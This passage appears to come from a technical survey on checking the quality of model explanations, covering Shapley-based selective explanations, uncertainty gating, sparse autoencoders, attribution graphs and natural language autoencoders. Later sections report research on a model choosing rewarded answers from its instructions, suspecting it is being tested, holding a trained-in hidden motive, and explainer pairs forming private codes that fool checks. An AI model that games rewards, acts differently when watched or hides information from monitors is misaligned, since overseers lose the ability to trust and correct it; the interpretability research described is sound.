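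The coverage target controls how much work the program does, but it does not set a minimum quality for the explanations. At 70% coverage, the program flags about 30% of inputs and accepts the rest, whether the explanations are all excellent or all poor. The share it flags can change when new inputs differ from the calibration set.

For a flagged input, the program computes a sampled explanation and mixes it with the amortized one:

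final explanation = λ · amortized explanation + (1 − λ) · sampled explanation

Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the inputs into groups with similar values of the signal and derive the best λ for each group from the calibration data. If A is the average squared error of the amortized explanations in a group and V is that of the sampled ones, and the sampling is unbiased and independent, their formula amounts to λ = V/(A + V). The mixture then has an average squared error of A·V/(A + V), which is smaller than either A or V. With four sampled orders of the toy model, V is 8:

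| Amortized explanation's error on x2 and on x3 | A | λ | Average squared error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 each | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 each | 32 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

Mixing in even a bad amortized explanation improves slightly on sampling alone, as long as its weight is suitably small. A and V are unknown in practice, but λ can be estimated by comparing each calibration input's amortized explanation with two independent sampled ones, whose errors cancel out on average. The weight is right only for the group as a whole, so for a particular input the mixture may be worse than the sampled explanation.

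Sampling m orders of d features requires m·d + 1 model outputs, so 12 orders of 30 features require 361. If the program samples for only 30% of inputs, the average falls to about 108 outputs per input, though every input also needs a pass through the explainer and the error predictor.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two language models and on tabular datasets. They compared their signals with an oracle that ranks the amortized explanations by their actual error, measured against the high-quality explanation of each input. Both signals came close to the oracle at identifying low-quality explanations. The mixture was more accurate than either of its parts, and the method improved the worst amortized explanations. In one example, a language model had classified a restaurant review as negative. The amortized explanation missed the phrase "not amazing" and had a mean squared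 error of 0.31, while the selective explanation included it and had an error of 0.07.

The oracle, however, judges a fast explanation by its agreement with the slow one. If the amortized explainer returns 10, 4 and 4 for the toy model, its error is zero by this standard, and an ideal signal would accept it. Removing x2 would still lower the output by 8. Shapley residuals would show that x2 interacts with another feature, but a signal trained on the distance to the Shapley values can't. Because the method only predicts how far the fast explanation is from the slow one, it misses any fit error in the slow one.

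### Using the explained model's own uncertainty

The signals described so far require at least one extra explainer or error predictor. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) instead use the explained model's epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from having seen too little relevant data), which they measure before generating any explanation. They hypothesise that explanations of a model's behaviour will be unstable and unfaithful where the data leave that behaviour poorly determined.

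They estimate epistemic uncertainty from the variance of the predicted probability across several versions of the model. A random forest already contains many decision trees, so computing the variance across them takes almost no extra work. For a neural network, they make 50 predictions, each with a different random set of its units switched off. For logistic regression, they train 20 models on resampled data. For gradient-boosted trees, which have no estimate that takes as little computation, they train a separate random forest and use its variance. They warn that the forest's variance can be misleading where the two models draw the boundary between classes differently.

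If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the program can do one of two things. Under routing, it explains the uncertain inputs with a more thorough method and the others with a cheap one. Under deferral, it gives no explanation for the uncertain inputs. Deferral saves computation because the program never generates those explanations. Let m be the number of model evaluations that the uncertainty estimate takes, d the number that an explanation takes, and ν the share of inputs deferred. The cost relative to explaining everything is

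q = m/d + (1 − ν)

With m = 50, d = 5,000 for LIME and ν = 0.3, q is 0.01 + 0.7 = 0.71, so deferral reduces computation by 29%. This saving depends on the explanation taking a lot of computation. Integrated gradients with 50 steps has d = 50, so the same 50 passes would double the computation before deferral saved any, and q would be 1.7. Deferral reduces total computation only if ν is larger than m/d.

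The same reasoning gives the cost of routing. If the cheap method takes c evaluations and a share ν of the inputs goes to the expensive one,

q = m/d + ν + (1 − ν) · c/d

With c = 500 and the other LIME figures unchanged, q is 0.38. Every input then receives an explanation, but the calculation assumes that the more compute-intensive method corrects the errors in the uncertain ones.

That assumption is doubtful. Mikriukov and colleagues tested computation and quality for deferral, and their support for routing is an argument from the same relationship between uncertainty and instability. Most of those tests used TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values for tree models. The instability they measured there was a change in the exact explanation after a small change to the input, with no computation error that a longer run could reduce. If uncertain inputs are a problem because the model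 itself behaves erratically near them, a more precise explanation will still reflect that behaviour.

### What the signal says about stability

Mikriukov and colleagues tested the signal on four tabular datasets, on wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and the location of proteins in bacteria. They added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs and compared the explanations before and after. They measured stability with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two explanations rank the features identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

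The main result is a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and stability in nearly all combinations of dataset, model and explanation method. But each correlation compares averages at different noise levels, usually seven. More noise makes the average input less familiar to the model and changes the average explanation, so the two averages would be strongly correlated even if uncertainty didn't predict which individual explanations were fragile. On photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was a perfect −1.0, which means only that uncertainty increased and stability decreased at every step. One of the attacks used to alter inputs had just three strengths, and three unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation of −1 one time in six.

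Comparisons between individual inputs are better evidence. For three of the datasets, Mikriukov and colleagues divided the test inputs into equal groups with low, medium and high uncertainty. They drew 50 inputs from each group and added the same amounts of noise to all of them, so the noise can't account for differences between the groups. At every noise level, the explanations were most stable in the low group, slightly less stable in the medium group and much less stable in the high group.

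They then tested deferral on 500 inputs per dataset at ten noise levels, and counted an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. The table gives the share of released explanations that were stable. The column for no deferral follows from the precision and recall they report at the other rates:

| Dataset | No deferral | 30% deferred | 50% deferred | 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64.5% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 78.8% |
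| Dry beans | 81.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Rice | 87.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The signal works very well for beans and rice but poorly for wine, where more than a quarter of the released explanations were still unstable after the program deferred half. Some of the signal's success probably comes from distinguishing heavy noise from light noise, since this test pooled the noise levels and measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs.

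Deferral also withholds good explanations. At a 50% deferral rate, the program released only 57% of the stable explanations for wine and rice and 61% of those for beans. The result for beans is close to the best possible, because only 19% of the explanations were unstable, so deferring half of them had to withhold many stable ones. At a 30% deferral rate, the program released 85% of the stable bean explanations and lost little precision.

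An explainer could have predicted the weak result for wine from how little the uncertainty varied between inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues measure this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the uncertainty by its mean. For the random forest, the ratio was 0.50 for wine, 1.57 for beans and 1.44 for rice. If nearly all inputs are equally uncertain, the uncertainty can't separate them. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the wine result to subjective quality ratings, which add noise to the whole dataset.

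With a neural network and LIME, the gains were smaller, and on the wine dataset, deferral slightly reduced average stability, from 0.747 with nothing deferred to 0.725 with half deferred. Halving the computation may still be worthwhile, but there the program discarded explanations that were no worse than the ones it kept.

### Stable and faithful are different

A stable explanation can still be wrong. An explainer that ranked the features in the same order for every input would have a τ of 1 at any noise level, regardless of the model. A faithful explanation can also look unstable, because it sometimes has to change abruptly. For example, if the model returns the larger of x1 and x2, its output at (0.50, 0.51) depends on x2, but slight noise can make it depend on x1 instead.

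Mikriukov and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately. They took the 50 inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 at random. For each input, they replaced the top one to five features in SHAP's ranking with their median values in the training data and measured the squared change in the log-odds. The changes were much larger in the low-uncertainty group. The researchers conclude that uncertainty separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

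The experiment doesn't establish that, because confident predictions have more room to change. Suppose two explanations are both perfectly faithful, and replacing the top features brings both predictions to a probability of 0.5:

| Original probability | Log-odds | Squared change | Variance if each tree votes yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 21.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

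The first change is about 130 times as large as the second, although neither explanation is better than the other. The last column shows why this matters for random forests. If every tree votes 0 or 1, the variance across trees is p·(1 − p), so the inputs with the lowest variance are the ones with the most extreme predictions. Real trees can also return intermediate probabilities, so the relationship is looser in practice. A fairer test would compare the effects of replacing the top-ranked features and replacing randomly chosen features of the same input. The random group in this experiment instead consisted of randomly chosen inputs, whose top-ranked features were replaced as in the other groups.

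In a second experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the models. For inputs with high uncertainty, the explanations gave more of their weight to the noise columns. They treat this as a sign of poor explanations, but it may equally be a sign of a poor model, since a classifier trained with ten noise columns for every real one may well learn to use some of the noise. An explanation that gave weight to those columns would then be faithful, much like LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers.

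GPEC, which Hill and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a signal tied more closely to the explanation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions, to explanations already computed for other inputs. Its measure of similarity between inputs accounts for the shape of the decision boundary, the surface that separates the model's classes. Uncertainty about a prediction doesn't capture that shape. A weighted sum can describe a flat boundary perfectly, even right next to it, where the prediction is uncertain, but may describe a jagged one badly even when the prediction hardly varies across versions of the model. However, the boundary reflects only the model's decisions, so an explanation of its numerical score can be wrong even where the boundary is simple.

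### Confidence and the choice of threshold

The simplest signal is the probability a classifier gives its answer. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) audited this signal for typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. A company might use one to choose which department should handle a customer's message. Brom tested Laya, which has public weights, and Jev, which is available only through an online interface.

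Confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right, but a poor guide to whether its explanation was faithful. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was between 0.80 and 0.96. The rank correlation between a decision's confidence and the fidelity of its explanation was never stronger than 0.38 in either direction. Brom reports this as a description of the data, without a significance test.

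A correlation of 0.38 would make a weak filter. If the two quantities were jointly normal and we kept the more confident half of the decisions, about 63% of their explanations would be better than the median, compared with 50% for a random half. With a rank correlation of 0.90, it would be about 86%.

This shows that a signal can predict errors in a model's answers well but errors in the explanations badly. The two kinds of error have different causes. A model can confidently reach a correct answer through an interaction between words, which a list of word weights can't express. A single misleading word can also lead it to a wrong answer, in which case the list can correctly identify that word. The result doesn't refute uncertainty gating, which uses variance across versions of a model and was tested mostly on tables of numbers.

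Limited access to the model can also make it harder for a method to detect its own bad explanations. Jev's interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, and Brom found no method that gave calibrated intervals for the effect of a single word under that rounding. If removing a word lowers a probability from 0.974 to 0.971, both values appear as 0.97. Repeating the query would return the same rounded numbers, so the variation between runs would be zero even though the word's effect was missing.

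Even a signal that ranks explanations well needs a threshold, and Brom's results on accepting answers show how easily a threshold can fail. The task was to find a confidence level above which at least a chosen share of answers, such as 95%, would be right. The obvious procedure, picking the level that meets the target on a calibration sample, missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations on new data of the same kind. The most favourable threshold on a finite sample looks good partly by chance, so it does worse on new data. Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test rules out accuracy below the target, never failed in those evaluations, but it usually accepted fewer answers.

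The same precaution would work for explanations. Suppose a user wants at least 95% of the accepted explanations to be within some tolerance of a reference explanation. A coverage of 70% doesn't ensure this. Finding that 96 of 100 accepted calibration explanations pass isn't enough either, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 91%. If the threshold were fixed in advance and no explanation failed, 59 reference explanations would be enough for 95% confidence, the same number that Anchors needs to accept a rule. The program would compute them once and could then accept thousands of explanations without checking each one.

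Such a guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble the calibration sample. Brom calibrated a threshold for Jev on English text, where 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, and applied it to 51 other language versions of the same task. The threshold met the 95% target in eight of them. English had exceeded the target by 1.2 percentage points, and every version in which accuracy fell by at least that much missed it.

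## Rebuilding a network's internal states from their explanation

An explainer can check a weighted sum or a rule against the model's outputs. An explanation of an activation, one of a network's internal states, doesn't predict an output, so it needs a different test. The usual test is to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. A poor copy means that the explanation left something out. Because the original activation is always available for comparison, the method can give every explanation a reconstruction score without human labels or a slower reference method. A good copy is harder to interpret, because an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

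### The remainder of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from many activations, and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that its training rewards accurate copies made from few directions, but not directions that people can understand. A person or another model names the directions afterwards, by looking at what the inputs that activate each one have in common. The part of the activation that the weighted sum misses is the remainder:

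remainder = activation − (weight₁ · direction₁ + weight₂ · direction₂ + …)

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1) and the dictionary contains "Texas", which is (1, 0, 0), and "capital city", which is (0, 1, 0). The autoencoder represents the activation as 3 parts Texas and 4 parts capital city. The copy is (3, 4, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, 1). The copy captures 25/26, or about 96%, of the activation's squared length.

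A small remainder can still have a large effect. If a later part of the network multiplies the third number by 10 and adds up all three, Texas contributes 3, capital city contributes 4 and the remainder contributes 10. The 4% that the explanation left out accounts for 59% of the result. The reconstruction score can't show this because it measures how much of the activation is missing, not what the network does with the missing part.

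### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, include the part of a model's computation that they leave unexplained. Each graph covers one prompt, and its nodes are the input tokens (words or parts of words), the learned concepts that become active, and the likely outputs. Its edges show how much one node contributes to another. The concepts come from a replacement model, which imitates the original using components that people can inspect. Wherever the two models' results differ, an error node adds the difference, so the graph adds up to what the original model computed.

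Two scores summarise how much the error nodes contribute. For the graph replacement score, the program divides the credit for the output among the nodes that feed it, then divides each of those nodes' credit in the same way, and so on. Nothing feeds an error node, so every path ends at an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of the credit that reaches the input tokens. For the graph completeness score, the program measures the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from concepts or tokens. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that matter more to the output.

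In the example above, the autoencoder rebuilt 96% of the activation, but completeness where the network adds the three numbers is 7/17, or 0.41. Completeness can also differ from replacement. If five steps lead from the input to the output and error nodes supply 10% of the influence at each step, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A long computation can therefore have a low replacement score even when each step is well explained.

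Neither score measures whether the concepts are named correctly. Šekrst and Geld describe a graph by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A concept labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". If someone relabelled that concept "California", every edge and both scores would stay the same. To test the label, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas concept with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is strong evidence for the label, but each claim needs a separate experiment, and Šekrst and Geld note that producing even one such graph takes a lot of human effort.

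### Explanations in plain English

Natural language autoencoders put the words themselves through the reconstruction test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. The method uses two modified copies of the language model it explains. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a vector. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstructor's vector, training minimises

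loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over activations collected from a large body of text. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) puts this loss on a common scale:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so FVE is R² applied to vectors.

Training begins with a warm start. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Then the two train together. The verbalizer receives a higher reward for explanations that lead to better copies of the activations, while the reconstructor learns to make better copies from whatever the verbalizer writes. The versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated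 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for departing from its style keep the explanations in English, but neither rewards the verbalizer for accuracy.

### Which claims are true

The explanations contain many false claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether anything in the method's own output could identify them. They ran the version built for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, then had another model split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of general claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details.

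Deleting a claim from an explanation may help show whether the claim is faithful, because a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should be of little use to the reconstructor. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. The results were noisy for individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

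Repetition is another signal of whether a claim is true. Researchers produced explanations for each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. An auditor can apply this test without knowing what the text says, but it requires several explanations instead of one, and a verbalizer could make the same mistake at neighbouring positions.

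These tests check explanations against the text, which may differ from what the activation contains. One explanation included a false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean name for the annals of the Joseon dynasty. A model processing a text about the period's records could well have represented those annals anyway, and the claim would then be false about the text but true about the activation. A verbalizer might also produce a correct guess about the text that has no basis in the activation.

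### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026), a single-author preprint, tests claims by changing them instead of deleting them. The audit uses a publicly released verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. A language model picks out the specific claims in each explanation and rewrites them one at a time to say something else, leaving the rest of the text alone. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. A score of 0 means the reconstructed activation is no closer to the right activation than to a wrong one, and a score of 1 means it points in exactly the same direction as the right one.

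The original explanations scored 0.84, but very few of the 1,517 claims were grounded:

| Drop in score that counts as grounded | Share of claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2% to 5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0% to 2.2% |

Dingeto treats these shares as lower bounds because the test often misses information that is present. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific facts at the same rate, the middle figure would rise to about 7.5%, still leaving most claims without a detectable effect. But edits that change more than the intended claim can inflate the shares. When a different model wrote the edits, nearly a third were invalid, mostly for this reason, and this inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

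Changes to the whole explanation had much larger effects:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the words that carry the content | 0.04 |

The score depends more on the explanation's overall meaning than on any one fact in it. Dingeto also fitted simple linear models, called probes, to read facts directly from the activations. The probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general topic. Many of the details in an explanation are probably not in the activation, at least in a form that probes can read, and the verbalizer adds them anyway. A false detail does not lower the score if the copy would have been the same without it.

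*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different test, which checks whether the reconstructor can pick out the right explanation from a set of alternatives. It did so in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is compatible with guessing. The test treats the verbalizer's own explanation as true, but that explanation may already contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false texts. The result is still evidence that a high score can identify the right activation without confirming each claim about it.

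An informal post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, seems to contradict these findings. Its author replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once, and FVE fell by 0.219 on average. Replacing the topics and descriptions of style while keeping those specifics lowered it by only 0.072. On Anthropic's public version, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. These results suggest that the reconstructor relies heavily on specifics, even though about 90% of those in explanations from the model the author trained were false.

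The results are compatible if the specifics identify the topic together. Suppose an explanation names five Korean kings, none of whom appears in the text. Changing one leaves four that still point to Korean history, so the copy barely changes. Changing all five to French kings removes every reference to Korean history. In one of the post's examples, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which changes both the name and the subject, from maps to payments. A claim can therefore fail Dingeto's test because other claims carry the same information, and a group of claims can affect the copy even if all of them are false.

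### Copying the text

Part of a high score may come from repeating the input. An activation depends on the text that produced it, so a verbalizer can help the reconstructor by quoting the last few words. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that earlier work found the paragraph about the final token to be by far the most important part of an explanation. In the paper's own test, a version trained to write only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full explanation.

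Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well activations can be reconstructed from the original text alone. They trained one version of the method to read activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its explanations reached an FVE of about 0.8. A reconstructor given only the text of those 12 tokens, without an explanation, reached 0.64, so the input text was enough to achieve most of that score. This problem is probably milder in the ordinary version, where the verbalizer's longest quotation averaged 2.8 tokens, compared with 11.2 in the 12-token version.

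Copying can't account for everything in the explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the secret words during training. They also could not have copied the words from the text, though they might have guessed some from its hints.

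### Private codes

A claim can also affect the copy for the wrong reason. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they can develop a code that works only between them. If the verbalizer happens to write "mirror" for many activations that represent a compass, the reconstructor learns to produce a compass activation from "mirror". The verbalizer then gets a high reward for continuing to write "mirror".

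Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on artificial stories, where the right answers were known exactly. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The audit read an activation after the object but before the activity, so the activation could not contain the last two. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation scored 0.94:

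| What the explanation stated | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the one true claim was ungrounded and three false claims were grounded. The activity had the largest effect even though the story hadn't reached it. Checking whether a claim affects the score would therefore have pointed a user towards the wrong claims. All five runs with standard training developed such codes, and in the affected categories the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

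A second reconstructor can expose the code. Dingeto trained one that never saw the first pair's explanations, so it couldn't learn their conventions. When it scored the same texts, the share of grounded claims in the coded categories fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reconstruction. It only has to be trained once, and a method could then report both scores for every explanation. A large gap would be a warning, but a small one wouldn't prove that the claims are true, because both reconstructors can ignore the same false detail.

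It is unclear how common such codes are in larger systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, reordered them and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite explanations without changing their meaning, which moved the copy only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. These results are evidence against codes hidden in particular phrasings, but the tests would miss the code in the table. A good paraphrase of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror, so a reconstructor that has learned to associate mirrors with compasses would lose little accuracy.

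An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a larger model can also get a high score with false text. Its authors trained two versions for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. One began with ordinary summaries, and the other with summaries that Claude had written to be false:

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
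| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions have almost the same final FVE, but the ordinary version made about eleven times as many true claims. The false version may have developed a code, or it may have relied on the few things it got right. Claude usually quoted the last word correctly even when told to make everything up, and the last word accounts for much of the score. Scoring the explanations with an independent reconstructor would help distinguish these possibilities.

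Training did remove some irrelevant content. In another run, every summary used for the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer dropped it within 100 rounds of training, probably because explanations have a length limit and a sentence that never varies gives no information about a particular activation. The reward discourages text that doesn't help rebuild the activation, but a false statement can help if it varies with the activation.

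### What a rising score says about the explanations

If FVE measures the quality of explanations, explanations should improve as it rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that as FVE rose during training, explanations became more informative in five tests, such as inferring a user's occupation from the explanation, although some gains were small. On a classification task, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Over the same training, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant and the writing got worse.

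Bazzani and Mossing tracked more measures for longer, using Qwen3-8B. All of them improved greatly in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, some continued to improve, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem or to reveal when a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising. They suggest that the verbalizer replaces information useful to an auditor with details more useful to the reconstructor. An increase in the reward is therefore better evidence of improvement when it comes early in training.

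Comparing scores between models is even riskier. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.61 for Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 and 0.70 for the paper's own autoencoder for the smaller Qwen model. But Anthropic's explanations contained far more true claims, so choosing between the two by FVE would mean picking the one with more false claims. The size of that gap means little, because the models and the procedures for judging claims differ.

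### Adding an outside check to training

Since reconstruction doesn't reward truth, several researchers have added a separate reward for it. Bazzani and Mossing trained their verbalizers for another 50 rounds with a language model judging the explanations against the surrounding text. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other measures. When they applied the same kind of reward throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement about a university's Korean language programme, this verbalizer wrote of an "activity highlighting language or cultural contribution".

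The post on swapped names used a simpler reward, the share of names and numbers in an explanation that occur in the source text. After 800 more rounds of training, this share had risen from 12% to 42%, but reconstruction barely improved, with FVE going from 0.413 to 0.419. The share counts only exact matches and is also what the training rewarded, but language models that compared the old and new explanations preferred the new ones 84% of the time.

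Both rewards can only check claims against the source text, so they can't directly correct claims about what the model is thinking. They might even make those claims more misleading. A verbalizer that has learned to be accurate about names and dates will look more trustworthy, but the training does nothing to improve its other claims.

Dingeto proposes training the explained model instead. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during its own training. They have to read chosen facts from the activation, and their errors count towards the model's loss:

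total loss = language-modelling loss + w · loss of the added predictors

The model therefore learns to store those facts in a form that is easy to read. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers trained on such models described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The improvement was partial on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. About 44% of the words that the verbalizer attributed to the text were actually in it, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. Probes recovered the same facts from the activation much more reliably than the verbalizer did.

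This makes the probe a better check than the reconstruction score. Dingeto simulated someone replacing a true word in an explanation with a false one. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but a false word chosen to keep the score as high as possible lowered it by only 0.022. A new probe on the RECAP model still rated the true word above the chosen false word 95% of the time. On the ordinary model, it did so 51% of the time, no better than chance.

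The remedy covers only the facts that someone chose before training, and for other words the RECAP model had no advantage. Making 64 words readable did the model no clear harm, but making 512 readable raised the language-modelling loss by 0.14 to 0.20, equivalent to giving the correct next token a 13% to 18% lower probability on average. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. An auditor also can't apply RECAP to a finished model without changing the model under investigation. And a fact can be easy to read without affecting the model's behaviour, which hardly changed when Dingeto altered the activations directly.

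### Claims about what the model is thinking

People want these explanations mainly for their claims about a model's plans or suspicions, but the source text can't show whether those claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them by intervention. Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and according to the explanation, it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this made the model stop using "rabbit" and end about half of its attempts in "mouse" or "house".

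The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edited text into a vector with a predictable effect. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because adding a vector for "mouse" might promote that word whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and adding the resulting vector produced more odd numbers, although the edit did not mention them. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but argue that the activation might represent the instructions and not a belief about them. The behaviour was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public interface.

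Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked whether explanations could reveal that a model suspects a test when it doesn't say so. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so they varied things that ought to affect it. The explanations mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the prompts were more realistic. They also mentioned it more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards a representation of being tested, and less often when they pushed them away from it. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't calibrated, so if 20% of explanations mention testing, that doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

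Explanations can be useful to an investigator even if many of their claims are wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% of the time without them. An investigator can follow up a lead and discard it if it is false, and Anthropic looks for recurring themes and confirms them by other methods. Someone who has only one explanation and its reconstruction score can't make these checks.

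The explanations were less useful for working out what an answer had depended on. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and collected cases where it answered incorrectly. They removed the mark to find out which of those answers it had caused, then asked a judge to work this out from the explanation of the activation at the mark. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that these explanations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this may be because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, a reader could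 not tell whether the mark had caused the answer even from a perfect copy of the activation.

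## Checking a language model's explanations of its own answers

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, may be a list of decisive words or a paragraph of reasons. This method doesn't require access to the model's activations, which a natural language autoencoder needs. Although the model is explaining its own answer, it can write a plausible reason without using any information about how it reached that answer. A user can check the explanation by asking the model how sure it is, or by testing the explanation against the model's behaviour on altered inputs.

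### Asking the model how sure it is

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure models' stated confidence in their explanations. They tested three OpenAI models on 100 questions from each of five mathematics and common-sense datasets. Each model either gave every word in the question an importance score or wrote out a chain of thought, the steps of reasoning that lead to the answer. The models also stated their confidence in the explanation, from 0 to 100%.

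Stated confidence averaged 94.46% and was almost always 100%, so it was of little use for separating good explanations from bad ones. In one example from the paper, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model must work out how many Steven has. The explanation gives "peaches" an importance of 60% and "Jake" and "Steven" 20% each, with a confidence of 100%. The answer is 17 + 11 = 28, but the explanation gives neither number any weight, even though changing 11 to 12 should change the answer and changing peaches to pears should not. The prompt specified that the confidence was about the importance scores, but had the model state its confidence right after the answer, so the model may have rated the answer instead.

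### Agreement between repeated explanations

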